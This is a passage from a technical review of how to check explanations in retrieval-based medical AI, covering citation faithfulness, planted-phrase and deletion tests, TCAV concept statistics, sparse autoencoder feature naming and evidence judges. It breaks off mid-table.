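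A citation found this way can't help her tell a correct label from a wrong one. If the search finds a supporting passage for all 810 correct labels and all 190 wrong ones, 81% of the reports with a citation have the correct label, the same proportion as before the search. To catch errors, the search would have to give different results for correct and wrong labels.

One remedy is to search for documents about rival diagnoses as well. In the earlier example, the classifier gave pneumonia 68% and COVID-19 31%, so the program could search documents on both for findings that distinguish the two diseases. Suppose, with made-up rates, that this revealed a conflict for 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. The doctor would have 195 films to re-examine, 114 with wrong labels and 81 with correct ones. Of the other 805 films, 729 (91%) would have the correct label.

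This requires more searching and a longer prompt, and it leads to 81 unnecessary reviews. Its benefit also depends on whether the film or the patient's records contain anything that distinguishes the two diseases. Ground-glass opacity occurs in both, so a rival search based on that finding would return support for both labels.

Another remedy is to search for contrary evidence, as Sahoo and colleagues do when they check the sentences of a medical answer. They start with 100 candidate papers when searching for support and 1,000 when searching for contradictions, which are rarer. Their system splits the 1,000 papers into sentences, keeps the sentences that contain any of 23 common negation patterns, and uses a language model to classify them. It ranked second among teams at finding contradictions in a 2025 public evaluation of biomedical question answering.

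The negation filter can also miss evidence against a label. It would discard "Ground-glass opacity is more typical of COVID-19 than of bacterial pneumonia", which counts against a pneumonia label but contains no negation. Searching for contrary evidence also can't replace searching for evidence of a rival diagnosis. Papers that contradict "Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia" would not necessarily mention COVID-19, and that sentence was true even though the film above was misclassified.

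### What poor retrieval does to the output

Deka and Singh tested whether PubMed abstracts help language models classify health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, retrieval lowered macro-F1 with three of the four prompts tested and raised it with the fourth only from 0.417 to 0.421. The worked examples in some prompts differed between the versions with and without retrieval, so the prompts without examples give the fairest comparison.

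Averaged over all the language models and prompts, the effect was close to zero. Macro-F1 was 0.394 without retrieval and 0.385 with it, while plain accuracy rose slightly, from 0.408 to 0.423. A clearer result came from supplying different evidence to systems that output only a label:

| Input | Text classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and retrieved abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
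| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Both kinds of system did much better with the reference evidence, so they could use good evidence. The retrieved abstracts barely helped the language models and made the classifiers much worse.

The effect also depended on where the claims came from. For claims based on PubMed abstracts, retrieval raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.118 to 0.502. For PUBHEALTH, a collection of public-health claims that makes up over half the test set, macro-F1 fell from 0.257 to 0.224. PubMed abstracts are authoritative but often can't settle a claim from a news story.

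In a system such as CBM-RAG, poor passages can change the explanation but not the predicted label, and mistakes in an explanation are harder to count. Deka and Singh had two master's students in biotechnology assess evidence written by language models, in a sample that included systems with and without retrieval. The students agreed on 56 outputs, and judged the evidence at least partly supported in only 11 of them.

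A search can also find only part of what an explanation needs. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. The ten retrieved passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. An explanation of the pneumonia label might need one passage on consolidation, another on conditions that look similar and a third on the patient's age group. An explanation based on only the first passage would sound too certain.

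To separate failures of retrieval from failures of reading, Banerjee and colleagues ran the same 50 questions in two ways. In one, the language model received ten passages from a search of all 609 articles. In the other, it received every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | All needed articles supplied |
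|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The models used the evidence well when it was certain to be there. But Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition removed most of the search problem in advance, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of retrieval and long prompts. In a fairer test, both methods had the same 11 research papers to draw on. Five models scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher with the full papers, on a scale from 0 to 1, but with only 38 answerable questions, the smallest of those differences could easily be chance. Three open-weight models, tested on 200 questions, showed the same pattern.

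Models sometimes overlook relevant facts in the text they are given. When Banerjee and colleagues placed two relevant facts in a long text, GPT-5 cited each of them at least 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited one 65% of the time and the other 21%. Irrelevant documents can also interfere with reading. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) describes a test built on recent theoretical papers, in which some models did worse with a mix of useful documents and unhelpful ones on the same topic than with no documents at all.

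### How much do filtering and reranking help?

Designers can argue that better search would prevent many of these errors. They can filter out unsuitable sources or add a reranker, a second model that compares each passage with the query more closely and reorders the results.

The evidence for filtering is encouraging but modest. Deka and Singh simulated a system that used retrieved abstracts only for the kinds of claim where retrieval tended to help. The classifiers' macro-F1 was 0.567, compared with 0.386 with constant retrieval and 0.547 with none, so most of the gain over constant retrieval came from ignoring bad passages. The language models scored 0.381, compared with 0.343 with constant retrieval and 0.331 with none. These figures are probably optimistic because Deka and Singh chose the rule using the same data they tested it on. They also used a reranker throughout, so reranking did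 not prevent the losses from retrieval.

Huang and colleagues compared four search methods on the double-checked part of MedExpert. F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. Combining two methods gave 0.34, but combining four gave only 0.29, so adding more search models doesn't reliably improve results. Sahoo and colleagues found that filtering embedding-based results made contradictions easier to find but supporting papers harder to find. Their reranking step, together with a worked example in the prompt, raised the share of sentences with a citation from 50% to 100%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the cited papers support the sentences.

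A reranker can move a guideline above a vaccination leaflet, or reject both with a suitable cut-off, but it can't add a document that the collection lacks. It also can't detect whether the "consolidation" score responds to breathing tubes. If the classifier has labelled a COVID-19 X-ray as pneumonia and the query asks about pneumonia, a good reranker will put the best passage about pneumonia first.

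## Does the explanation rest on the document it cites?

A hospital guideline can support the sentence "Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia" without having influenced it. This fact almost certainly appeared in a large language model's training data, so the model could have written the same sentence without the guideline in its prompt.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call these two properties citation correctness and citation faithfulness. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Entailment scoring, in which a model judges whether a passage implies a sentence, can test only for support, because it compares two finished texts.

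Support is enough for a claim about medicine as long as somebody checks the citation. If the guideline does say that consolidation is a common sign, the doctor can rely on the sentence whether the model took it from the guideline or from memory. Influence matters more when nobody checks, and when the documents change. Suppose a new edition of the guideline shortens a course of antibiotics from seven days to five. A language model that relies on the passage will start writing "five days", while one that relies on memory may keep writing "seven days" and cite the new edition as the source.

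### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They used Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia pages can answer. For each question, they gave the model five retrieved passages and collected an answer with citations. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and ran the model again. The bare phrase states no fact, so they treated a new citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

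The result depended heavily on which passage received the phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant passage that the first answer hadn't cited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

These percentages appear to cover only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If the remaining cases count as not citing the altered passage, the 57% falls to between 36% and 40%. Wallat and colleagues also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. They acknowledge that the test assumes the added words don't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

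### A controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the missing control. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. A program then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from a cited sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence hadn't cited.

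In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

The control measures how often the model cites the passage when the planted words are absent:

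attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | not planted)

The control rate must be zero for passages that the first answer didn't cite. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the program always picks the model's most probable next word, so it produces the first answer again, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

The control changes the conclusion for passages that the first answer had cited elsewhere. Under a loose count that accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, Qwen cited these passages in 100% of cases without the planted words, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the model already cited. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, to between 79% and 90%. Under a stricter count that accepts only a citation for the original sentence, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough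 questions for a reliable estimate.

Testing random passages from other questions required a new experiment, because swapping one in could by itself attract a citation. The four models almost never cited such a passage when it was unaltered, doing so in 17 of 7,625 cases.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. During that training, an agent earns a reward when its final answer matches a reference answer. These are the percentages of cited sentences whose citation moved to the previously uncited passage:

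| Dataset | Qwen baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline's rate on Wikipedia questions as about one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate on RAGTruth is far lower for every model. RAGTruth's passages come from the web and its answers are longer, but four datasets are too few to show which difference matters. A hospital therefore can't assume that any of these rates would hold for its own guidelines.

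None of the agents detectably improved on the baseline. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement could have been missed. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search scored 3 points worse than the baseline on RAGTruth. The lack of detectable improvement is to be expected, since the agents' rewards depend on the answer, and for R-Search also on its search steps, but never on the citations.

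The comparison has some weaknesses. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions. Khan and Bhuyan also did not include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

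Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand. A moved citation is also weak evidence of where the first answer came from. Qwen may well have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article and then switched its citation when the prompt changed. Or a model could write from memory, attach the best-matching passage and keep the same citation after the words were planted. The one-in-seven figure measures how easily a few words can redirect a citation. The share of sentences written from memory could be higher or lower.

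### What triggers a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find what makes it add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between starting a citation and ending the sentence. If copying one activation restores a missing citation, that activation contributes to the decision to cite.

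For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the supporting document states that Kampala is the capital. An early layer of the model marks "Uganda" in the question as a word that also occurs in the document. Copying the activation at that word between two runs was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though both runs used the same question.

The model's internal representation of "Kampala" was not one of the strongest influences on whether it cited, as it should have been if citations depended mainly on how the model had produced its answer. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that a separate process based on matching names may decide whether to cite. Their evidence comes from one small model and simple factual questions, and they haven't traced the connections between the components they found.

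If other models work similarly, systems that search by concept name could be especially prone to the problem. A search for "consolidation" mostly returns passages that contain the word. The explanation has to mention consolidation too, so nearly every retrieved passage would share that term with it, whether or not the language model had used what the passage says.

### Deleting the evidence

A more direct test of influence is to delete the cited text and see what changes. Shen (2026) did this in *SAE-Audit* for predictions of whether a clinical trial will finish or stop early. The input is the trial's protocol, which describes the trial's design before it begins.

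Shen compared two ways of explaining such a prediction. In the first, a sparse autoencoder finds named concepts in the protocol, and a linear model called a probe predicts the outcome from them. The explanation lists the concepts with the largest weights and the passage where each is most active. In the second, a language model reads the protocol, makes its own prediction and quotes up to five pieces of evidence for it. Shen tested the second method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra.

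The test uses two measures:

comprehensiveness = average of |f(x) − f(x without r)|

sufficiency = average of |f(x) − f(r alone)|

Suppose a language model reads a trial's protocol and predicts a 60% chance that the trial will stop early. If the prediction drops to 45% when the cited passages are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.15. If it is 55% when the model sees only those passages, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good signs, because removing good evidence should change the prediction a lot, and good evidence alone should nearly reproduce it.

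Deleting any text can disturb a prediction, so Shen repeated both tests with random passages of similar length. The results for 250 protocols were:

| | Probe | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after deleting cited passages | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Change after deleting random passages | 0.051 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Ratio of the two changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Change when only cited passages remain | 0.073 | 0.226 | 0.140 |
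| Change when only random passages remain | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.174 |
| Prediction identical after deletion | 0% | 37% | 14% |

Deleting cited evidence changed DeepSeek's predictions more than the probe's, but DeepSeek's predictions also changed a lot when Shen deleted random passages it hadn't cited. Without the random passages, DeepSeek's explanations would have looked better than the probe's. The probe did not keep its advantage on a second task, predicting the number of participants, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

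For 37% of the protocols, DeepSeek returned the same probability after losing all the evidence it had cited. This doesn't prove that it had ignored the evidence. DeepSeek used only 14 probabilities, all multiples of 5%, so rounding could hide a small change. The protocols may also have repeated the same information elsewhere.

In a simpler check, Shen's program searched the protocol for each quotation, allowing for small differences in wording. Across the two tasks, it couldn't find 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations, a problem that rounding can't explain. A system with document search could run the same check on every quotation before a doctor reads the explanation, with almost no extra computation.

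All of the probe's quotations were verbatim, because a program copies them from the protocol, but some don't support the concept beside them. In Shen's own example, the probe lists the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" and cites the words "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". The concept did contribute to the prediction, but the quoted words don't mention any cancer subtypes. A passage can therefore influence a prediction without supporting the concept it is cited for, and the reverse is also possible.

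In this experiment, the cited evidence is part of the protocol, which the model under test takes as input to make its prediction. CBM-RAG and HepDecide cite guidelines and other documents that their classifiers never receive, so the deletion test can measure only how their explanations change.

### When deletion misses an influence

For a written explanation, researchers usually measure how much less probable a sentence becomes when one passage is missing:

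sᵢ = log p(sentence | all passages) − log p(sentence | all passages except i)

Suppose a language model gives the sentence about consolidation a probability of 0.30 with the guideline in the prompt and 0.03 without it. The score is log(0.30/0.03), or about 2.3. If the prompt also contains a radiology paper that makes the same point, removing the guideline might lower the probability only to 0.28, for a score of 0.07. The guideline may have shaped the sentence just as much as before, but the paper can now supply the same information when the guideline is removed.

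*Cited but Unused* (2026) found that deletion scores poorly predicted whether a claim came from a passage. Across six models, their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Deleting all the passages at once did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, a method that deletes many random combinations of text and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The paper's explanation is that the language model can produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from memory.

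*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing one piece of information and collecting several new answers. It states that its method has the same limit, because information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to extend deletion scores so that they separate information in the prompt from memory. The method sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest into shares of the total, and credits every passage whose share is at least average. If even one score is slightly above zero, at least one passage must meet that threshold, so the rule would credit a passage even if the language model wrote almost entirely from memory.

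Changing the evidence can reveal more than deleting it. Wallat and colleagues propose that a faithful model should change its statement or use other evidence if someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document. In the antibiotics example, a researcher could change "five days" to "nine days" in the passage. If the explanation still contains "five days" and still cites the passage, the citation is no longer correct, and the number must have come from somewhere else.

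Wallat and colleagues didn't run this test, but Shen ran a similar one. In another part of SAE-Audit, a language model receives a list of the concepts found in a protocol, with a note on whether past trials with each concept more often finished or stopped early. The list raised DeepSeek's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) from 61% to 71%. When Shen reversed every note, it fell to 18 points below its level with no list, so DeepSeek's answers clearly depended on the notes. GPT-5.6-Terra scored about the same with reversed notes as with no list.

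### Removing sources in combination

If two passages make the same point, a researcher can remove both. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents an early tool for this, RAGE, which looks for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the language model's answer. It can also start with no sources and look for the smallest set whose addition changes the answer to a chosen one. It tries single sources first, then pairs, and so on, starting at each size with the sources that seem most relevant.

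In one demonstration, a user asks Llama 2 which of three tennis players is the best, and it answers Roger Federer. RAGE finds that every combination of sources leading to "Federer" includes a document that ranks players by matches won, and that moving this document from first place to second changes the answer to Novak Djokovic. The document's influence therefore depended on its position in the prompt as well as its content. Similarly, a guideline passage might affect an explanation only when it comes first. The paper gives worked examples like this one but no measurements of how well the tool performs.

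The effect of removing one document may depend on which others were retrieved with it. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) look for patterns that hold across every combination of the retrieved sources. Under a retention rule, the output always has a certain property when particular sources are present, and under an omission rule, it always does when particular sources are absent.

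In their main example, a chatbot wrongly plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation for Long COVID. The prompt contains five documents, and the search finds one minimal retention rule: the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present. Neither document is enough by itself, so a medical expert would know to review both.

Omission rules can also handle cases where either of two sources is enough to produce a sentence, as may happen with the guideline and the radiology paper. Suppose the sentence about consolidation remains when either source is removed but disappears when both are. Removing one source at a time would suggest that neither matters, while the rule would correctly identify the pair. If the sentence instead remains with no sources at all, the language model can write it from memory, but it may still have used the guideline when the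 guideline was there.

Testing every combination of sources takes a lot of computation. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations, so two sources give 4, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. The search avoids some of these tests by starting with all the sources and moving to smaller sets. A retention rule must hold for every larger set that contains its sources, so when one set fails, the search can rule out all its subsets. With ten sources, Rorseth and colleagues needed about 250 calls to the language model to find all the omission rules, 500 for the retention rules and 750 for both. They estimate that this takes a few minutes, and that much larger collections can become intractable. A hospital could run the search for an occasional audit, but a doctor is unlikely to wait for it with every film.

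*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the computation needed to remove one source at a time. The number of calls depends on how precise the estimates need to be, not on the number of sources. The experiments use a model with only one billion parameters, and the method doesn't solve the problem of sources that repeat each other.

Language models' memory also made the rules less reliable. Rorseth and colleagues tested three commercial models on questions that should require two specific sources, and told the models to answer "N/A" if the sources weren't enough. The models often guessed instead, and many guesses were right. As a result, the search found retention rules that left out a necessary source and missed many omission rules it should have found. Faults in the dataset contributed too, because some supposedly irrelevant sources contained useful facts.

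### The classifier's reasons

In a system like CBM-RAG, removing the guideline from the language model's prompt may change the sentence about consolidation, but the pneumonia score will still be 68%. If researchers show that the sentence disappears without the guideline, and that no planted phrase can move its citation, they have good evidence that the language model relied on the guideline. But they would get the same results even if the classifier's "consolidation" score actually responded to breathing tubes. A bridging sentence, which gives a medical fact as the classifier's reason, could also pass these tests, because the language model may really have taken the fact from the guideline.

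Shen's test of the probe does examine the predictive model itself, because the deleted passages are part of the probe's input. The equivalent for a chest X-ray is to cover the breathing tube in the film, leave the lungs visible and run the classifier again.

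## How can the reliability of each link be measured and reported?

Deleting a passage from the prompt tests whether the language model used it, but not whether the search was right to link it to a concept. The doctor also needs to know how often such links are wrong. She can't tell from a similarity score of 0.82 for a passage on consolidation whether one such link in a hundred is wrong or one in three. To find out, researchers have to test the concept and the passage separately and compare the scores with links that people have checked.

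### Is the concept more than noise?

To rule out meaningless concept vectors, Kim and colleagues use a t-test on the TCAV scores from their repeated training runs. It checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. If 500 runs for "consolidation" average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, t is about 4.5. The concept easily passes the test, although it raises the pneumonia output in only 52% of pneumonia films. With so many runs, the test can detect an effect too small to matter to a doctor.

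*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept with random concepts. It trains more vectors to separate one random set of images from another, then tests whether their average score differs from the concept's, with a threshold of p < 0.01. The random average is often very close to 0.5, but this version doesn't have to assume so.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts tested, because meaningless vectors vary more than the test assumes. The paper's alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples and the other examples, trains a vector on the shuffled labels, and repeats this 500 times. A concept passes only if its sensitivity stands out from those of the vectors trained on shuffled labels. The permutation test had a false positive rate of 0%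 on the same concepts.

Testing more concepts requires more shuffles. With 60 concepts and an overall threshold of 0.05, the usual correction requires each concept to have a p-value of at most 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can give is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no concept could pass. A researcher would need about 1,200 shuffles.

A concept can pass all these tests and still have the wrong name. If every film in the consolidation set also shows a breathing tube, the vector will differ clearly from random vectors because of the tubes. To check for this kind of error, Kim and colleagues sort images by how closely they match the vector. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the vector encoded business clothing. A radiologist could likewise sort chest films by consolidation score and look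 for tubes near the top.

### Does the concept score stay the same?

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another from the same model and concept, because the comparison images are sampled at random. The first score would suggest that the concept matters, and the second that it doesn't.

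Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and image-text models show the same pattern. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because the score depends only on whether each film's sensitivity is positive or negative.

Suppose 60 of 100 pneumonia films have clearly positive sensitivities and the other 40 have sensitivities very close to zero. A tiny change in the vector could make all 40 positive in one run and negative in the next, so the score would change from 1.0 to 0.6. Using more random examples would make the change in the vector smaller, but the 40 sensitivities could still change sign.

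Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. If one score has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.02.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue that dividing the examples makes each vector noisier. They train one vector on all the examples and replace each film's yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

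vote = Φ(α × S)

Here S is the film's sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. If the errors are normally distributed, one choice of α makes the vote equal to the probability that the film's true sensitivity is positive. Suppose the error in S has a standard deviation of 0.4 and nothing else is known about the true value. A sensitivity of 0.2 then gives a vote of Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and a sensitivity of 1.2 gives Φ(3), or 0.999. The original TCAV counts each as a full vote.

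Averaging several runs helps an analyst who uses the original TCAV score, while with the gradual score, the analyst can include all the examples at once. Neither approach protects against badly chosen concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept pointed in quite different directions when researchers took the examples from different datasets. A hospital could therefore build a second consolidation vector from another hospital's films and check whether the two point in similar directions.

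### Can a reader predict when the concept is active?

Activation prediction tests how well the name given to a sparse autoencoder's feature predicts when the feature is active. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to name each feature from the texts that activated it most. A second language model was given only the name and some new texts, and predicted which of them would activate the feature. The median correlation between its confidence and whether the feature was active was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science abstracts and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy abstracts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

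Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the French health technology company Doctolib, applied the method to medical document search in *Explanations that Transfer*. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding of each question and passage as 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active. The search compares these sparse lists, so the features are part of how it ranks passages.

They trained the autoencoder on CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts with 2,000 questions. MedGemma, a small medical language model, described each feature with a name and a sentence, based on the five passages and five questions that activated it most and two passages that did not activate it. A typical description had the name "bone" and a sentence about bone tissue and regeneration. MedGemma then received only a feature's description and a new text, and estimated the probability that the feature was active.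 The test used up to three texts in which the feature was among the 20 strongest features and up to three in which it was inactive.

| Collection | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CURE (used for training) | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MIRIAD | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| NFCorpus | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| R2MED Biology | 0.23 | 0.62 |

On CURE, MedGemma gave the higher probability to the active text in about 74% of pairs. The feature names were still somewhat informative on the five unseen collections, but much less so. A hospital that adds its own guidelines to such a system can't assume that the old feature names describe the new texts equally well.

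The correlations are far below those for astronomy, but the comparison isn't direct because O'Neill and colleagues used larger language models and whole abstracts on a narrower range of subjects. In the medical study, the original embedding dimensions reached a correlation of only 0.21 on CURE, so the sparse features were easier to name. A list of each feature's most distinctive words did as well on CURE as MedGemma's description.

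Five doctors also tried the task, and Bouchacourt and Brison found that their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the doctors expected the passage not to activate the feature, but it did. This is much better than MedGemma's result, but the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of about 2,400. The result therefore shows that the best names are good but gives little information about a typical one. A single doctor would probably do worse than the average of five.

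The sparse version reduced search quality on MIRIAD, which the autoencoder had not trained on. It scored 68.8 and the original embeddings 77.2 on the measure Bouchacourt and Brison used, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards relevant passages near the top of the results. On CURE, the sparse version scored higher, at 57.1 compared with 53.1, but as far as Bouchacourt and Brison know, the original embedding model had not trained on CURE's sources. A system could therefore give a clearer account of its links but find fewer of the right documents.

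Activation prediction can also fail to detect when a feature stays inactive on text that should activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated a feature, then counted how many of them activated it. Among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, since people rated 79% of a sample of texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

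Suppose a feature named "consolidation" is active on only half of the films that show consolidation. The name could still score well on an activation test that mostly uses films from that half. On the other films, the program would not search for consolidation, and the doctor would see no sign that anything was missing.

### Does the passage support the claim?

Once a concept has passed its own tests, the passage still has to support what the explanation says about it. Suppose the claim is "Consolidation on a chest X-ray suggests pneumonia in a young child." The scores in this table are invented, but they show how the tests can disagree:

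| Passage | Similarity | Entailment | Doctor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In children with fever, consolidation suggests pneumonia. | 0.86 | 0.95 | Supports |
| In adults with fever, consolidation suggests pneumonia. | 0.84 | 0.81 | Wrong age group |
| A child without consolidation may still have pneumonia. | 0.85 | 0.10 | Different claim |
| A dense patch on a toddler's film usually means a lung infection. | 0.62 | 0.35 | Supports |

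**Similarity** is cheap, and a search program has already computed it. But it would accept the first three passages here and reject the fourth, which supports the claim in different words. An example from Bouchacourt and Brison shows how this happens inside a real search. The question asks what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need. The search ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and a passage that contains the answer 23rd. Because their program scales each list to the same length, a feature's contribution to the similarity is its value for the question multiplied by its value for the passage:

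| Feature | Acne passage | Passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 × 0.306 = 0.056 | 0.183 × 0.000 = 0.000 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 × 0.375 = 0.150 | 0.400 × 0.248 = 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 × 0.229 = 0.050 | 0.220 × 0.000 = 0.000 |
| Infant health | 0.400 × 0.000 = 0.000 | 0.400 × 0.109 = 0.044 |
| Total of these four | 0.256 | 0.143 |

The acne passage ranked higher because it repeats words such as "laboratory" and "monitoring". The passage with the answer recommends blood tests every three months but uses neither word. The four features in the table account for 53% of the acne passage's similarity and 35% of the other's, so the table explains only part of the ranking. It still shows an engineer that the patient's age contributed nothing to the acne passage's similarity, whereas an ordinary embedding would give her only the final score.

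**An entailment model** estimates whether a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. It can distinguish "suggests pneumonia" from "may still have pneumonia", which similarity scores often can't. It may miss a difference that depends on medical knowledge, such as whether a rule for adults also applies to children. Splitting the passage into sentences can also remove context, such as an "Adults" heading several paragraphs earlier. In Deka and Singh's experiments, neither text classifiers nor language models reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 on health claims, even with the reference evidence.

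**A language-model judge** can follow longer instructions, for instance to check the age group, the dose and the direction of an effect separately. But it may rely on medical facts from its training and accept a true claim that the passage doesn't support. The GPT-5.4 judge in Huang and colleagues' test missed most of the errors that clinicians had marked.

Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, gave small language models a task close to concept-to-document linking. The models read retrieved descriptions of rare diseases that affect coordination and answered yes or no to whether each disease had a given sign, such as tremor. Unclear evidence counted as no. Measured against links compiled by experts, the models' F1 scores were between 0.29 and 0.52. An F1 of 0.52 with equal precision and recall would mean that about half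 of the accepted links were wrong and that the models missed about half of the true ones.

The judges' errors may not fully explain the poor results, because in these runs the system also had to find which diseases and signs to ask about. Yang and Lee kept only signs whose names appeared somewhere in the disease descriptions, but the description of a particular disease may not mention all of its signs. A judge that correctly answered "no" from the text could therefore be marked wrong. But finding the true pairs was still hard when Yang and Lee fixed the lists of diseases and signs in advance.

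**Experts** can notice a wrong age group or an unusual phrase for consolidation, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Suppose two doctors each mark 90% of links as supported. If they answered at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the links. If they actually agree on 88%, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is:

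κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because their kappa is 0.33, the doctors should probably discuss their rules before anyone uses their labels to judge a program. They should also see only the passage and the claim, because a doctor who knows that the film shows pneumonia may accept a weak passage.

### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

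A score is calibrated if it matches how often the links are right:

P(supported | score = s) = s

About 90% of links scored 0.9 should be supported, and about 20% of those scored 0.2. To check this, researchers can group a labelled sample by score. With invented figures for 500 links:

| Average score | Links | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
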